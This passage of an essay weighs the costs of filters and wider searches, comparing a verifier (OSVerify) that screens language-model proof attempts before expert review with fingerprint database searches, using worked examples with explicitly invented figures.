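Filters and strict thresholds lose some true answers, which matters more when there are no others to find. If OSVerify rejects a valid proof, the language model can often write another, but a latent print has only one source. If an examiner wrongly excludes that person, or a strict standard makes the match inconclusive, widening the search further will not find another correct match.

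Filters use computing power to save expert time. OSVerify processed roughly 187,000 tokens for each of the 200 *Hard2Verify* solutions. That is likely to be worthwhile if the alternative is two and a half hours of a mathematician's time, provided the mathematician still gives full attention to the solutions that pass.

It may also be better to search less. Suppose experts have 1,000 hours, enough to review 400 solutions, and 1 per cent of solutions are valid. Without a filter, it makes sense to generate about 400 solutions, of which four will be valid. If OSVerify filters the solutions first, it takes about 940 to fill the same 400 reviews, and about nine of the 400 will be valid. Generating 10,000 would bring no further benefit unless some score decided which 400 the experts saw, and they would then be judging the winners of a much wider search. Developers can also limit this selection by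 stopping a search early or penalising unfamiliar answers, but this gives up some good answers.

For fingerprints, the decision depends on how many new sources a larger database adds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a larger database raises the chance that the true source is the top candidate from 25 to 30 per cent, but doubles the examiner's false acceptance rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If the examiner looks only at the top candidate and accepts 90 per cent of true matches, 10,000 searches will produce 450 more correct identifications and between six and seven more false ones. If the chance rose only from 25 to 25.1 per cent, they would produce nine more correct identifications and between seven and eight more false ones. A police force might accept the first trade-off, but the second would be hard to justify.
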